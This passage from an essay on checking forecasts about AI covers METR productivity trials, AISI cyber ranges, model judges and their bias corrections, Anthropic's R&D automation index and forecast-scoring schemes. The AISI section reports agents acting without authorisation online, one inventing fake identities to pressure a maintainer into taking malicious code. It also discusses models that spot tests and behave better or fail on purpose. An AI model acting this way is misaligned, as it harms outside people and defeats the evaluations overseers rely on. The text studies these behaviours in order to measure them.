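In a METR trial, forecasters made a similar mistake, this time about software. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. The work took place between February and June 2025, and the results appeared in July.

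| Estimate | Change in time taken when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured in the trial | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

All three groups of forecasters got the direction wrong, and their figures were far outside the interval. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them time. If METR had resolved the forecasts by asking the developers, it would have judged their original 24% to be nearly right. Similarly, in the biology trial, participants without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced.

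Before each assignment in the trial, the developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and how long without it. The finished task tested one of the two forecasts, so the trial could check up to 246 forecasts of task length. But nobody can observe how much time AI saved on an individual task. Forecasts of the overall effect, which was the trial's main question, could be checked only against a single comparison of averages.

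Assigning tasks, rather than people, to the AI and no-AI conditions made that comparison more precise. Each programmer did some tasks with AI and some without, so differences in general speed largely cancelled out. Differences in how much AI helped each person did not cancel out, and with only 16 people they could have a large effect on the result. Becker and colleagues say their result does not apply to all programming or to later models.

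One participant, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, thought the finding would go out of date even sooner. He found it plausible that AI had slowed him down a few months earlier, but much harder to believe with newer models, and he thought anyone still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake.

### Why the trial was hard to repeat

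METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. METR (2026) reported the results on 24 February. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18% for returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for new recruits (interval −15% to +9%). METR regards these estimates as unreliable and thinks the real savings were probably larger.

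The problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

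Random assignment doesn't correct for tasks that developers never submit. Suppose that AI halves the time for 40 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60. The true average saving is 20%. If developers hold back half of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial contains 20 tasks with a 50% saving and 60 with none, and the average saving falls to 12.5%. That estimate is correct for the 80 submitted tasks but too low for all 100.

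Developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin toss ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the hardest, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers using AI agents often worked on something else while they waited, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task.

METR is considering several changes. Shorter, more intensive and perhaps better-paid experiments could reduce refusals. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, though the work would be less like their normal jobs. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would make them less selective about the tasks they submit, but it would also make people even more reluctant to join, and the results would be less precise.

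The biology trial had less of this problem. It kept 64 people in each group for nearly all the sessions, and being assigned to the internet group did not slow anyone's regular work. In workplace trials, the selection problem is likely to grow as AI becomes more useful, so the results could become less reliable as the effect gets larger.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

Experiments without human participants need no recruitment and can be much faster. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

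AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

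Ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty. A 95% interval for the true success rate p contains every value for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard deviations:

|0.3 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10).

Solving for p gives the following intervals:

| Model | Successful attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
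| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally good, a gap of at least three successes in either direction would still occur about 26% of the time, so the completion counts alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. AISI has other evidence that it was, because the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that range before.

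More attempts would narrow the intervals quickly. About 40 attempts with each checkpoint would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%, and 323 attempts would be enough to estimate a 30% success rate to within 5 percentage points. AISI could also learn more from each attempt by counting completed steps. The earlier checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Counting only full completions would show only part of that difference.

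However, if AISI ran the same range 323 times, it would know the model's success rate on that network quite precisely, but not how the model would do on other networks. As with forty forecasts about one underlying event, the effective number of results is limited. If results on the same network have a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited attempts on one range give no more information than two independent attempts, and unlimited attempts on two ranges give no more than four.

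Failures also depend on the token limit. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. The failures therefore show only that the model did not complete the attack within 100 million tokens, not that it cannot complete it.

At the other extreme, a test can become too easy. AISI's separate collection of shorter tasks had only six that would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same for five, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. More runs of those tasks would confirm that the models can do them, but would not show the longest tasks they could manage.

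### Predicting which research idea will work

Machine-learning research offers many more experiments to learn from. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Some of these questions, such as which of two ways of getting around a model's safeguards works better, are more relevant to AI safety than overnight questions about football or pig prices.

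The researchers took ideas and results from conference papers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs of ideas, gave it a tool for finding related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff. Without the training, leading models did little better than chance, even with the same search tool.

| Test | Pairs | Accuracy of the trained system | 95% interval, if pairs are independent |
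|---|---|---|---|
| All published test pairs | 1,585 | 77.0% | 75% to 79% |
| Published pairs on language-model topics | 45 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |
| Unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 47% to 78% |

The majority view of five human experts was right on 48.9% of the 45 language-model pairs, and the system was right on seven more pairs. The large test is much more convincing, although some of its pairs come from the same paper and are not independent, so its true confidence interval is wider than one that assumes independence.

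Published results are also a selected sample. Researchers usually publish a new idea when it beats an older one, so a system could do well by always choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. Unpublished ideas provide a stricter test. The system got 21 of 33 such pairs right, but random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

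The unpublished sample was small because researchers had to carry out the experiments, spending an average of 103.4 hours on each idea. At that rate, 323 new verdicts would take about 33,400 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work for one person. The 1,585 published verdicts took little new work only because other researchers had already run the experiments, so using them is a form of replay.

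*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, a 2026 successor, takes its outcomes from online leaderboards that rank methods by benchmark score. It reports that small trained models matched or beat leading general-purpose ones. The leaderboards may contain errors, and the paper covers only language processing. It also does not show that the predictions help researchers choose better projects.

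Neither result shows that a model is calibrated. Wen and colleagues scored which idea the system chose, not how confident it was. If the system stated probabilities, its calibration would be easy to check against the 1,585 known outcomes.

### Faster tests and less realistic ones

The fastest experiments tend to leave out the most real-world detail. AISI's ranges have no human defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms, gaps that AISI listed again in July 2026. A successful run therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once inside, but it does not settle a forecast about a well-defended company. More runs would not settle it either, because every run has the same gaps.

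Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models and found that in ten runs an agent had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. At an average rate of ten in 122, ten runs would have a 43% chance of showing no such behaviour.

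Test results can also be wrong if the model detects that it is being tested. An invented company or a network with no defenders could reveal the test, and the model might then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it detects a test, and it detects three-quarters of the tests. The measured rate would be 0.5%. After 10,000 runs, the 95% interval would be about 0.36% to 0.64%, a narrow range that excludes the true rate of 2%.

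The error could also go the other way, because a model that believes a network is simulated may attack it with less restraint than it would show towards a real one. Experimenters can test whether recognition matters by randomly assigning runs to two versions of the same test, one with obvious signs of being artificial and one without. Telling a 0.5% rate from a 2% rate would take about 860 runs of each version, which is feasible for automated tests. But if the model recognises both versions, the rates will match even if recognition changes its behaviour. Replaying real users' conversations, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-5.4, should give the model fewer clues that it is being tested.

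When a model recognizes that it is being tested, some results are weakened more than others. Mythos Preview's three successes are solid evidence that it could take over that network, whatever it believed about the test, because a model cannot complete a 32-step attack that is beyond its ability. Its seven failures are weaker evidence of a limit, because a model can fail on purpose to hide an ability. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence still of how a model will behave when it thinks the consequences are real.

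## Model judges checked against a small number of known answers

An experiment can settle a question only if somebody can build a test for it. Many questions about AI systems have no test and no set date when the answer will be known. Examples include whether a piece of medical advice was sound, and whether the person or the AI did most of the work on a research project. A model judge can produce a verdict from the record in seconds. At one verdict per second, 323 verdicts take under five and a half minutes.

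People can answer such questions too, but *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that labelling by hand is slow and expensive and that labellers disagree, which is a serious problem when a developer has to evaluate models continuously. OpenAI could check its forecasts of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour within weeks only because another model read the conversations. Model judges can check predictions far sooner and far more often than any other source of outcomes, but their weakness is their error rate.

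### What the judge can see

*Agent-as-a-Judge* writes the simplest arrangement as ŷ = J(x, C), where the verdict ŷ depends only on the item under review, x, and the material supplied with it, C. If the predictor had the same material, the judge has no evidence that the predictor lacked. Turtel and colleagues warn that a model trained on such verdicts can inherit the judge's biases and limitations. The resolver in their own system was also a language model, but it read news published after the prediction.

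Rereading can still help if the predictor ran out of time, because a stronger judge, or the same model with more time, may find a bug in a program or a gap in a proof. But rereading cannot supply facts that nobody has observed yet. Whether somebody will get around a safeguard next spring depends largely on such facts, so the judge can only offer another forecast on that question.

Some model judges gather evidence themselves, for example by running the program under review or opening the page that an answer cites. Their verdicts are more like the results of small experiments, because they use information the predictor may not have had.

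### Why more verdicts do not remove bias

Suppose a developer predicts that 5% of a model's answers will be seriously wrong, and this is correct. A judge catches 90% of the failures and clears 95% of the sound answers. Let f be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and c the share of sound cases that it clears. Then

reported rate = f × s + (1 − f) × (1 − c) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25%.

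The judge's false alarms (4.75% of all cases) outnumber the failures it catches (4.5%) because sound answers are much more common than failures. Together they produce a measured failure rate of 9.25%, with a 95% margin of about 0.6 points after 10,000 verdicts and about 0.06 points after a million. The developer can then be almost certain of a figure that is nearly twice the true one, and will wrongly conclude that its forecast was far too optimistic.

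The size of the error depends on the true rate:

| True failure rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 50% | 47.5% |

A tenfold improvement in safety, from 1% to 0.1%, moves the reported rate by less than a point.

A judge with the same bias for every model would still rank them correctly, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that bias can differ between models enough to reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge would itself answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, and model B gets those 80 right and fifteen more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. The judge marks both models against its own answers. It agrees with A on the 80 and on the fifteen that both get wrong, so it gives A 95. It agrees with B on the 80 and on the five that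 both get wrong, so it gives B 85.

When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade the ten best models on that test as of July 2024, the resulting order was badly wrong. A judge's ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r), where r is the share of each model's answers that the judge grades correctly. If the judge grades 95% of answers correctly, the difference must be more than 10 percentage points.

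### The labels behind the correction

If s and c are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Subtract (1 − c) from both sides of the formula for the reported rate and divide by (s + c − 1):

f = (reported rate − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1) = (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 5%.

The division requires s + c to be greater than 1, which means the judge must flag a larger share of failures than of sound cases.

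The corrected figure is very sensitive to c. If the developer assumes that the judge clears 95% of sound cases, the correction gives 7.2% when the true share is 93% and 2.8% when it is 97%. The judge's verdicts alone cannot show which value of c is right, because a reported rate of 9.25% could come from many failures and few false alarms, or the reverse. Only ground-truth labels for some of the cases can show which it is.

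With 400 randomly chosen cases, the developer would expect about 20 failures and 380 sound answers. The developer could then estimate s to within about 13 points and c to within about 2.2. When the formula combines both uncertainties, the failure rate has a margin of error of 2.6 points, however many verdicts the judge adds. Counting the failures among the 400 would have given a margin of 2.1 points, so in this example the developer would do better to ignore the judge.

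*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems skip the correction and either treat the judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, such as asking the judge several times. It proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate and allowing them to differ between regions of the data. A developer that cannot get exact error rates could also work with ranges, though the ranges still need evidence. If s lies between 85% and 95% and c between 94% and 96%, a reported rate of 9.25% means a true rate between 3.7% and 6.5%.

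### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same labels. It estimates the judge's overall bias directly, without working out s and c. In the running example:

1. The developer runs the judge on 10,000 cases whose outcomes it does not know. The judge flags 925 of them, or 9.25%.
2. It picks another 400 cases at random, finds out what really happened in each, and runs the judge on those as well.
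3. It compares the two on the 400. Suppose 20 cases really failed and the judge flagged 37. The judge has overstated the rate by 17/400, or 4.25 points.
4. It subtracts this from the figure in step 1, leaving 5%.

As a formula, with N judged cases and n labelled ones,

estimate = (average judge verdict over the N cases) + (average of truth − judge verdict over the n cases).

This gives the right answer on average, however bad the judge is, because the judge's mean verdict is added once and subtracted once. It also removes biases that nobody has thought of, which matters because Dorner and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every bias and correct each one.

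With N judge verdicts and n true labels, the variance of the estimate is Var(judge)/N + Var(truth − judge)/n. More verdicts shrink only the first term. The second is large when judge and truth often differ, and shrinking it takes more labels. Here the two differ in 5.25% of cases, slightly more than the 5% that fail, so the estimate is slightly noisier than a plain count of the labelled failures.

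The remedy is an average with weight λ on the prediction-powered estimate and 1 − λ on the plain count. When the judged cases greatly outnumber the labelled ones, the best λ is close to the covariance between the judge's verdicts and the true answers divided by the variance of the verdicts, which is 0.48 here. At the best weight, the average is never worse than the plain count alone.

| Use of 400 random labels, with unlimited judge verdicts | 95% margin on the failure rate |
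|---|---|
| Count the labelled failures and ignore the judge | 2.1 points |
| Correct with the estimated error rates s and c | 2.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 2.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 0.48 | 1.6 points |

To reach the 1.6-point margin without a judge, the developer would need about 677 labels. The judge has made each label worth about 1.7.

### At most twice the data

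Dorner and colleagues prove that a much larger gain is usually impossible. No unbiased method can multiply the value of the labels by more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The weighted average above reaches this limit when judge verdicts are unlimited. They then show how small ρ must be in the cases that matter most.

Let b be the share of the model's outputs that are truly good, and a the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the truth. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, the squared correlation ρ² between verdict and truth is at most 0.5. So n random labels, together with any number of judge verdicts, estimate b no more precisely than 2n random labels alone would.

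The condition a ≤ b means that the judge is right no more often than the model it evaluates, as is usual when a new model outperforms older ones. In the running example, a is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 94.75% and b is 95%, so a is slightly below b and the limit applies.

A judge that approved every case would also match the truth with frequency b. A judge with a ≤ b is therefore no more accurate, though it may be more useful. At best, such a judge flags every failure and wrongly flags one sound case for each. Every case it clears is then sound, and each flagged case has an even chance of being a failure. When failures are rare, this leaves about half the original uncertainty, which explains the factor of two.

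This reading makes the condition demanding for safety. If only 0.1% of a model's answers do serious harm, a judge has to be right more than 99.9% of the time for the limit not to apply, and even a judge with far more knowledge than the model can be less accurate than that.

The limit assumes that both the truth and the judge's verdict are yes or no, although Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with judges that give probabilities. It also assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample, and Dorner and colleagues note that other ways of sampling might do somewhat better. The limit applies to estimates of an average, not to the search for individual failures, where a judge can be very helpful.

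If the developer in the running example labels 200 cases that the judge flagged and 200 that it cleared, and weights the two failure rates by the sizes of the groups, the margin of error falls to about 1.1 points. Matching that with random labels would take more than 1,400 of them. The estimate is still sensitive to chance in the cleared group, where only about one of the 200 labelled cases would turn out to be a failure. Finding none, or three, would change the estimate noticeably.

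Measured gains have been modest. Dorner and colleagues calculated how far several judges could at most reduce the number of known answers needed on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers that experts had graded. With yes-or-no verdicts, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model, and on MMLU it was often much smaller. In the earlier studies they review, the effective sample size rarely grew by more than 50%.

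A judge therefore does little to shorten the wait for slow outcomes. If the limit applies, a developer who wants the equivalent of 323 verdicts still needs at least 162 labels. If each label depends on an event 90 days away, the developer has to wait 90 days for the first corrected estimate.

### A later and stronger judge

A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, with ε no greater than 1, Dorner and colleagues' limit becomes 2/ε. A judge with half as many mistakes can make each label worth up to four, and one with a tenth as many, up to twenty, though a given judge may fall well below these limits. The models in their experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Current judges are much more accurate, but so are the models under evaluation, and the limit depends only on the ratio of the judge's mistakes to the evaluated model's.

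When a model takes the lead, no stronger public model exists to judge it. A stronger one typically arrives about seven weeks later, which is soon enough to correct forecasts about the old model but too late to inform its release. Labels collected for earlier models may not carry over to a new one, because a judge's bias can vary greatly between models. A developer can assume that the judge makes the same errors on the new model as on the last one, but this replaces the labels the method calls for with an assumption.

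A stronger judge may still miss the same faults as the predictor. Suppose a developer measures s, the share of faults the judge catches, on faults that engineers planted and gets 90%, but the judge catches only 50% of the faults the model makes on its own. If the true fault rate is 5% and the judge wrongly flags 5% of sound cases, the reported rate is 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 7.25%. The correction turns this into 2.6%, about half the true rate. The labels have to come from the same kind of case as the verdicts they correct.

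Studies from 2023 and 2024, which Dorner and colleagues cite, found that models rate their own outputs more favourably than those of other models, and prefer long answers and lists regardless of quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for the length bias. On a set of machine-written summaries, people tended to give longer summaries higher scores (a correlation of 0.79), and correcting for length made it harder to pick out the best ones. The correction helped only where length was unrelated to quality, and nobody can tell whether that is the case without some human scores.

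The same paper found that GPT-4o-mini, at an ordinary setting for randomness, reversed 8% of its verdicts when asked again. Asking several times and taking the majority verdict would reduce that kind of error, but it would not correct a preference for length, because the preference is present each time the model is asked.

The known answers used to check a model judge may themselves come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which examines judges inside systems that try to improve themselves, used 54 code-quality cases as its standard. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Every agent and judge in the study came from the same model family. The paper acknowledges both weaknesses. Its agreement figures mostly measure whether one model agrees with another, so a mistake common to the family could be counted as a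 correct answer.

### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures that the company plans to publish regularly. One is the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction at AL3. At AL4, where it "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

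Anthropic reported that the share of its AI R&D work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% for March, which is consistent with those figures. Anthropic's own models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

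The error formula gives some idea of how far to trust the rise. Because the index was under 1% in February, the rating model must rarely have labelled ordinary work as "led by Claude" that month, unless Claude was already leading a great deal of work and the ratings missed nearly all of it. A false-alarm rate of 5% would otherwise have put the index above 1%. If the rate was still low in August, at 1%, and the ratings recognised between 70% and 100% of the work that Claude led, the true share that month was between 25% and 36%.

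But the false-alarm rate may have changed along with the work. By August, more than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above, with 26% at AL4 and none at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, just below the AL4 cutoff. Agents may also write more of the records that the rating model reads, and their accounts could overstate their role. The next table shows what a figure of 26% would mean under different error rates.

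| Claude-led work rated correctly | Other work wrongly rated as Claude-led | True share led by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 28% |
| 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 90% | 20% | 9% |
| 70% | 1% | 36% |
| 70% | 10% | 27% |

The share has risen since February in every row, assuming the February figure was about right. The August share could be anywhere from under a tenth to over a third.

Outside evidence supports rapid change but does not check the index itself. METR, which had extensive access to internal data, estimated that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This is the main estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the current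 acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty. But a doubling of speed is compatible with many shares of AI-led work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

METR's access produced one useful disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

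Asking Anthropic's staff who led each task would be easy, but their answers would be poor ground truth. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged even their own speed.

Automatic records are better where they exist. A model sorted sessions with Claude Code, a programming tool, by type of work, and Anthropic compared its labels with logs of whether any code had changed. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code showed changes. That figure is the share of positive verdicts that were correct, which differs from s, the share of real cases that the judge finds. In the running example, the judge finds 90% of failures, but only 49% of the cases it flags are failures. A log can also show that code changed without showing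 whose idea the change was.

To label tasks for the index independently, people outside Anthropic would have to draw their own random sample from a full list of tasks. They would need the original prompts, code changes and timestamps, since the agents may have written the summaries. They should not see the model's rating before giving their own. Two people should rate each task separately, because the line between "collaborates" and "leads" depends on judgment. If they often disagree, the index is less precise than "26%" implies. The labeling would also have to be repeated whenever Anthropic changed the rating model or how it keeps records.

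The sample has to include work that the model rated as not led by Claude. Anthropic's monitoring of its agents shows why. Mint reports that an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of the highest-priority cases. Reviewing those 50 helps find serious problems, but it doesn't show what the system failed to flag. Reviewing 50 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts a week would cover 2,600 in a year. If none contained a problem, the 3/n rule would put an upper limit of about 0.12% on the rate of missed problems.

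A fairly small audit would be enough to check the index. If the true share in August is near 26%, a sample of about 300 independent tasks would measure it to within 5 percentage points. If Claude led none of another 300 tasks sampled from February, the auditors could conclude with 95% confidence that the share was then below about 1%. If the tasks came in groups of ten from the same projects, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the August sample would need more than 1,600 tasks, so the auditors should take one task from each project where they can. Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor metrics such as this one, which would give them the access the audit requires.

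## Forecasts settled by other or later forecasts

A random audit can correct a model judge because somebody can find out the true answer for each sampled case. But no one will ever observe how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 under a mask mandate that the government did not impose, and a forecast about the year 2100 will resolve too late to correct the person who made it. Promising a reward for accuracy may not help. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that experts have little interest in a payment they would collect only after a catastrophe.

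A predictor can be corrected against a more careful judgment instead of the real outcome. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans and colleagues tried to predict people's slow judgments from their fast ones. People did back-of-the-envelope calculations and judged whether political statements were true. Because slow answers are expensive to collect, the researchers planned to train a model on many quick answers and fewer slow ones. They reported serious limitations in their data, so the project is more useful as an early statement of the idea than as evidence that the idea works.

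### A market settled by its last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a prediction market that needs no outcome:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds some private information and states a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last.
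3. The last forecast, r, takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the probability from q′ to q receives r × ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).
4. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee instead.

Suppose a forecaster moves the probability from 50% to 70%. If the last forecast is 80%, the payment is 0.8 × ln 1.4 + 0.2 × ln 0.6, or about 0.17. If the last forecast is 40%, the forecaster loses about 0.17.

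The flat fee removes an incentive to exaggerate. Agreement pays more when both forecasts are confident: a forecaster who moves the probability from 50% to 60% earns 0.02 if the last forecaster agrees, but one who moves it to 90% earns 0.37. Without the fee, someone forecasting just before the end could therefore gain by overstating the evidence and influencing the last forecaster. When at least k other people forecast between that person and the last forecaster, their information outweighs the exaggeration.

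Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for a large enough k. If each person gets a private yes-or-no hint that is right 70% of the time, the formula gives six. Finer hints need more people, because a small lie then barely lowers the liar's expected reward. The formula gives about 145 when the hints are as informative overall as the yes-or-no hint, but the rarest has a 5% chance and the closest two differ by only 0.1 in log-odds.

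Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, which means that nobody can gain on average by misreporting while everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that:

- all forecasters are rational, care only about their average payment, and know this about one another;
- they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since;
- different private information always leads to a different probability, so a forecast reveals what the forecaster knows;
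- once the true answer is given, one person's information says nothing about another's;
- everybody has at least a minimum amount of information, and no single hint is close to decisive.

Independence is the hardest of these to satisfy in practice. Suppose ten forecasters start at 50% and have all read the same test report, which is right 70% of the time. If each treats the others' forecasts as separate evidence, the odds are multiplied by 7/3 ten times and the market closes at 99.98%. The report is still wrong 30% of the time, and even then the payments reward everyone who pushed the price up.

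A later forecast can stand in for an outcome if it is calibrated. Let q be an early forecast, r a later one, and z the outcome (1 or 0). If events with a later forecast of r happen with frequency r, whatever q was, then

average of (q − z)² = average of (q − r)² + average of r(1 − r).

The last term is the same for everyone who forecast the same questions, so scoring early forecasters against r ranks them, on average, just as real outcomes would. But suppose some events have a 30% chance and all later forecasters say 10%. An early forecaster who said 10% gets a perfect score of 0, and one who said 30% gets 0.04. Their expected Brier scores against the real outcomes are 0.25 and 0.21, which reverses the ranking.

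The market also has other equilibria. Everybody could swap the meanings of "yes" and "no", or everybody could repeat the same number, though they would then earn nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these less plausible and name experiments as the most important next step. Lehmann describes an experiment with a simpler scheme, in which players who earned more when their reports matched soon coordinated on false reports, while players paid a fixed fee were more honest. The game was unusually easy to manipulate because people played it repeatedly and could see the possible payments. Lehmann reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding unverifiable answers and finds the evidence for them too weak to recommend using them yet.

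### Predicting another team's forecast

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tests a simpler method. It divides good forecasters into separate teams and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, their best strategy is to do the same.

In their first study, 1,284 people recruited online in early June 2021 answered ten questions about outcomes on 30 June, such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three rules for winning a $100 bonus. One group competed to predict the real outcomes most accurately. The reciprocal group competed to come closest to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a random draw.

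| Group | Median error score | Average error score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | 0.00 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.12 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.18 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.83 |

The scores are in standard deviations of the control group, and lower is better. Reciprocal scoring did significantly better than the control (p = 0.001) and about as well as scoring against outcomes (p = 0.40). On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, it did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes (p = 0.03). On the main measure, the gap between the averages for reciprocal scoring and scoring against outcomes was 0.06, with a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.19. The upper end of that interval is as large as the entire benefit of scoring against outcomes.

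Lehmann also objects that the participants predicted acknowledged experts, whom they had good reason to trust, rather than their peers. Those experts were competing on real outcomes, so we can learn little from the experiment about two groups that can rely only on each other's forecasts.

The second study came closer to that situation. Over two weeks in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies or bundles of policies would change the number. The teams ranked the policies' effects on deaths in 2020 similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The pooled median forecast of deaths in 2020 without a new policy was 280,000, but the reported total was just under 379,000.

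That single miss does not prove poor calibration, since the total was near the 75th percentile of the teams' own range. It does show how little the reward depends on the truth. Someone who had said 200,000 would have been 179,000 too low, but comparing that forecast with a median of 280,000 would have revealed an error of only 80,000. In general,

forecast − truth = (forecast − other team's median) + (other team's median − truth),

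and reciprocal scoring measures only the first difference on the right. It can correct a careless estimate that the other team did not share. It cannot correct a mistake in an epidemic model that both teams had read.

It may even discourage a forecaster from using information that no one else has. An engineer who alone knows about a flaw in a safeguard would score better by predicting what the uninformed team will say. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. But if the developer has kept the flaw secret, those chances are not independent, and the whole team is likely to miss it.

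Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using the method for long-range threats alongside ordinary scoring of forecasts that resolve. They argue that even modest improvements that only help planning one to five years ahead could save many lives. The method could show whether the forecasters who put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% understand the reasoning of those who put it at 6%, but not which group is right.

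### Checking forecasts against one another

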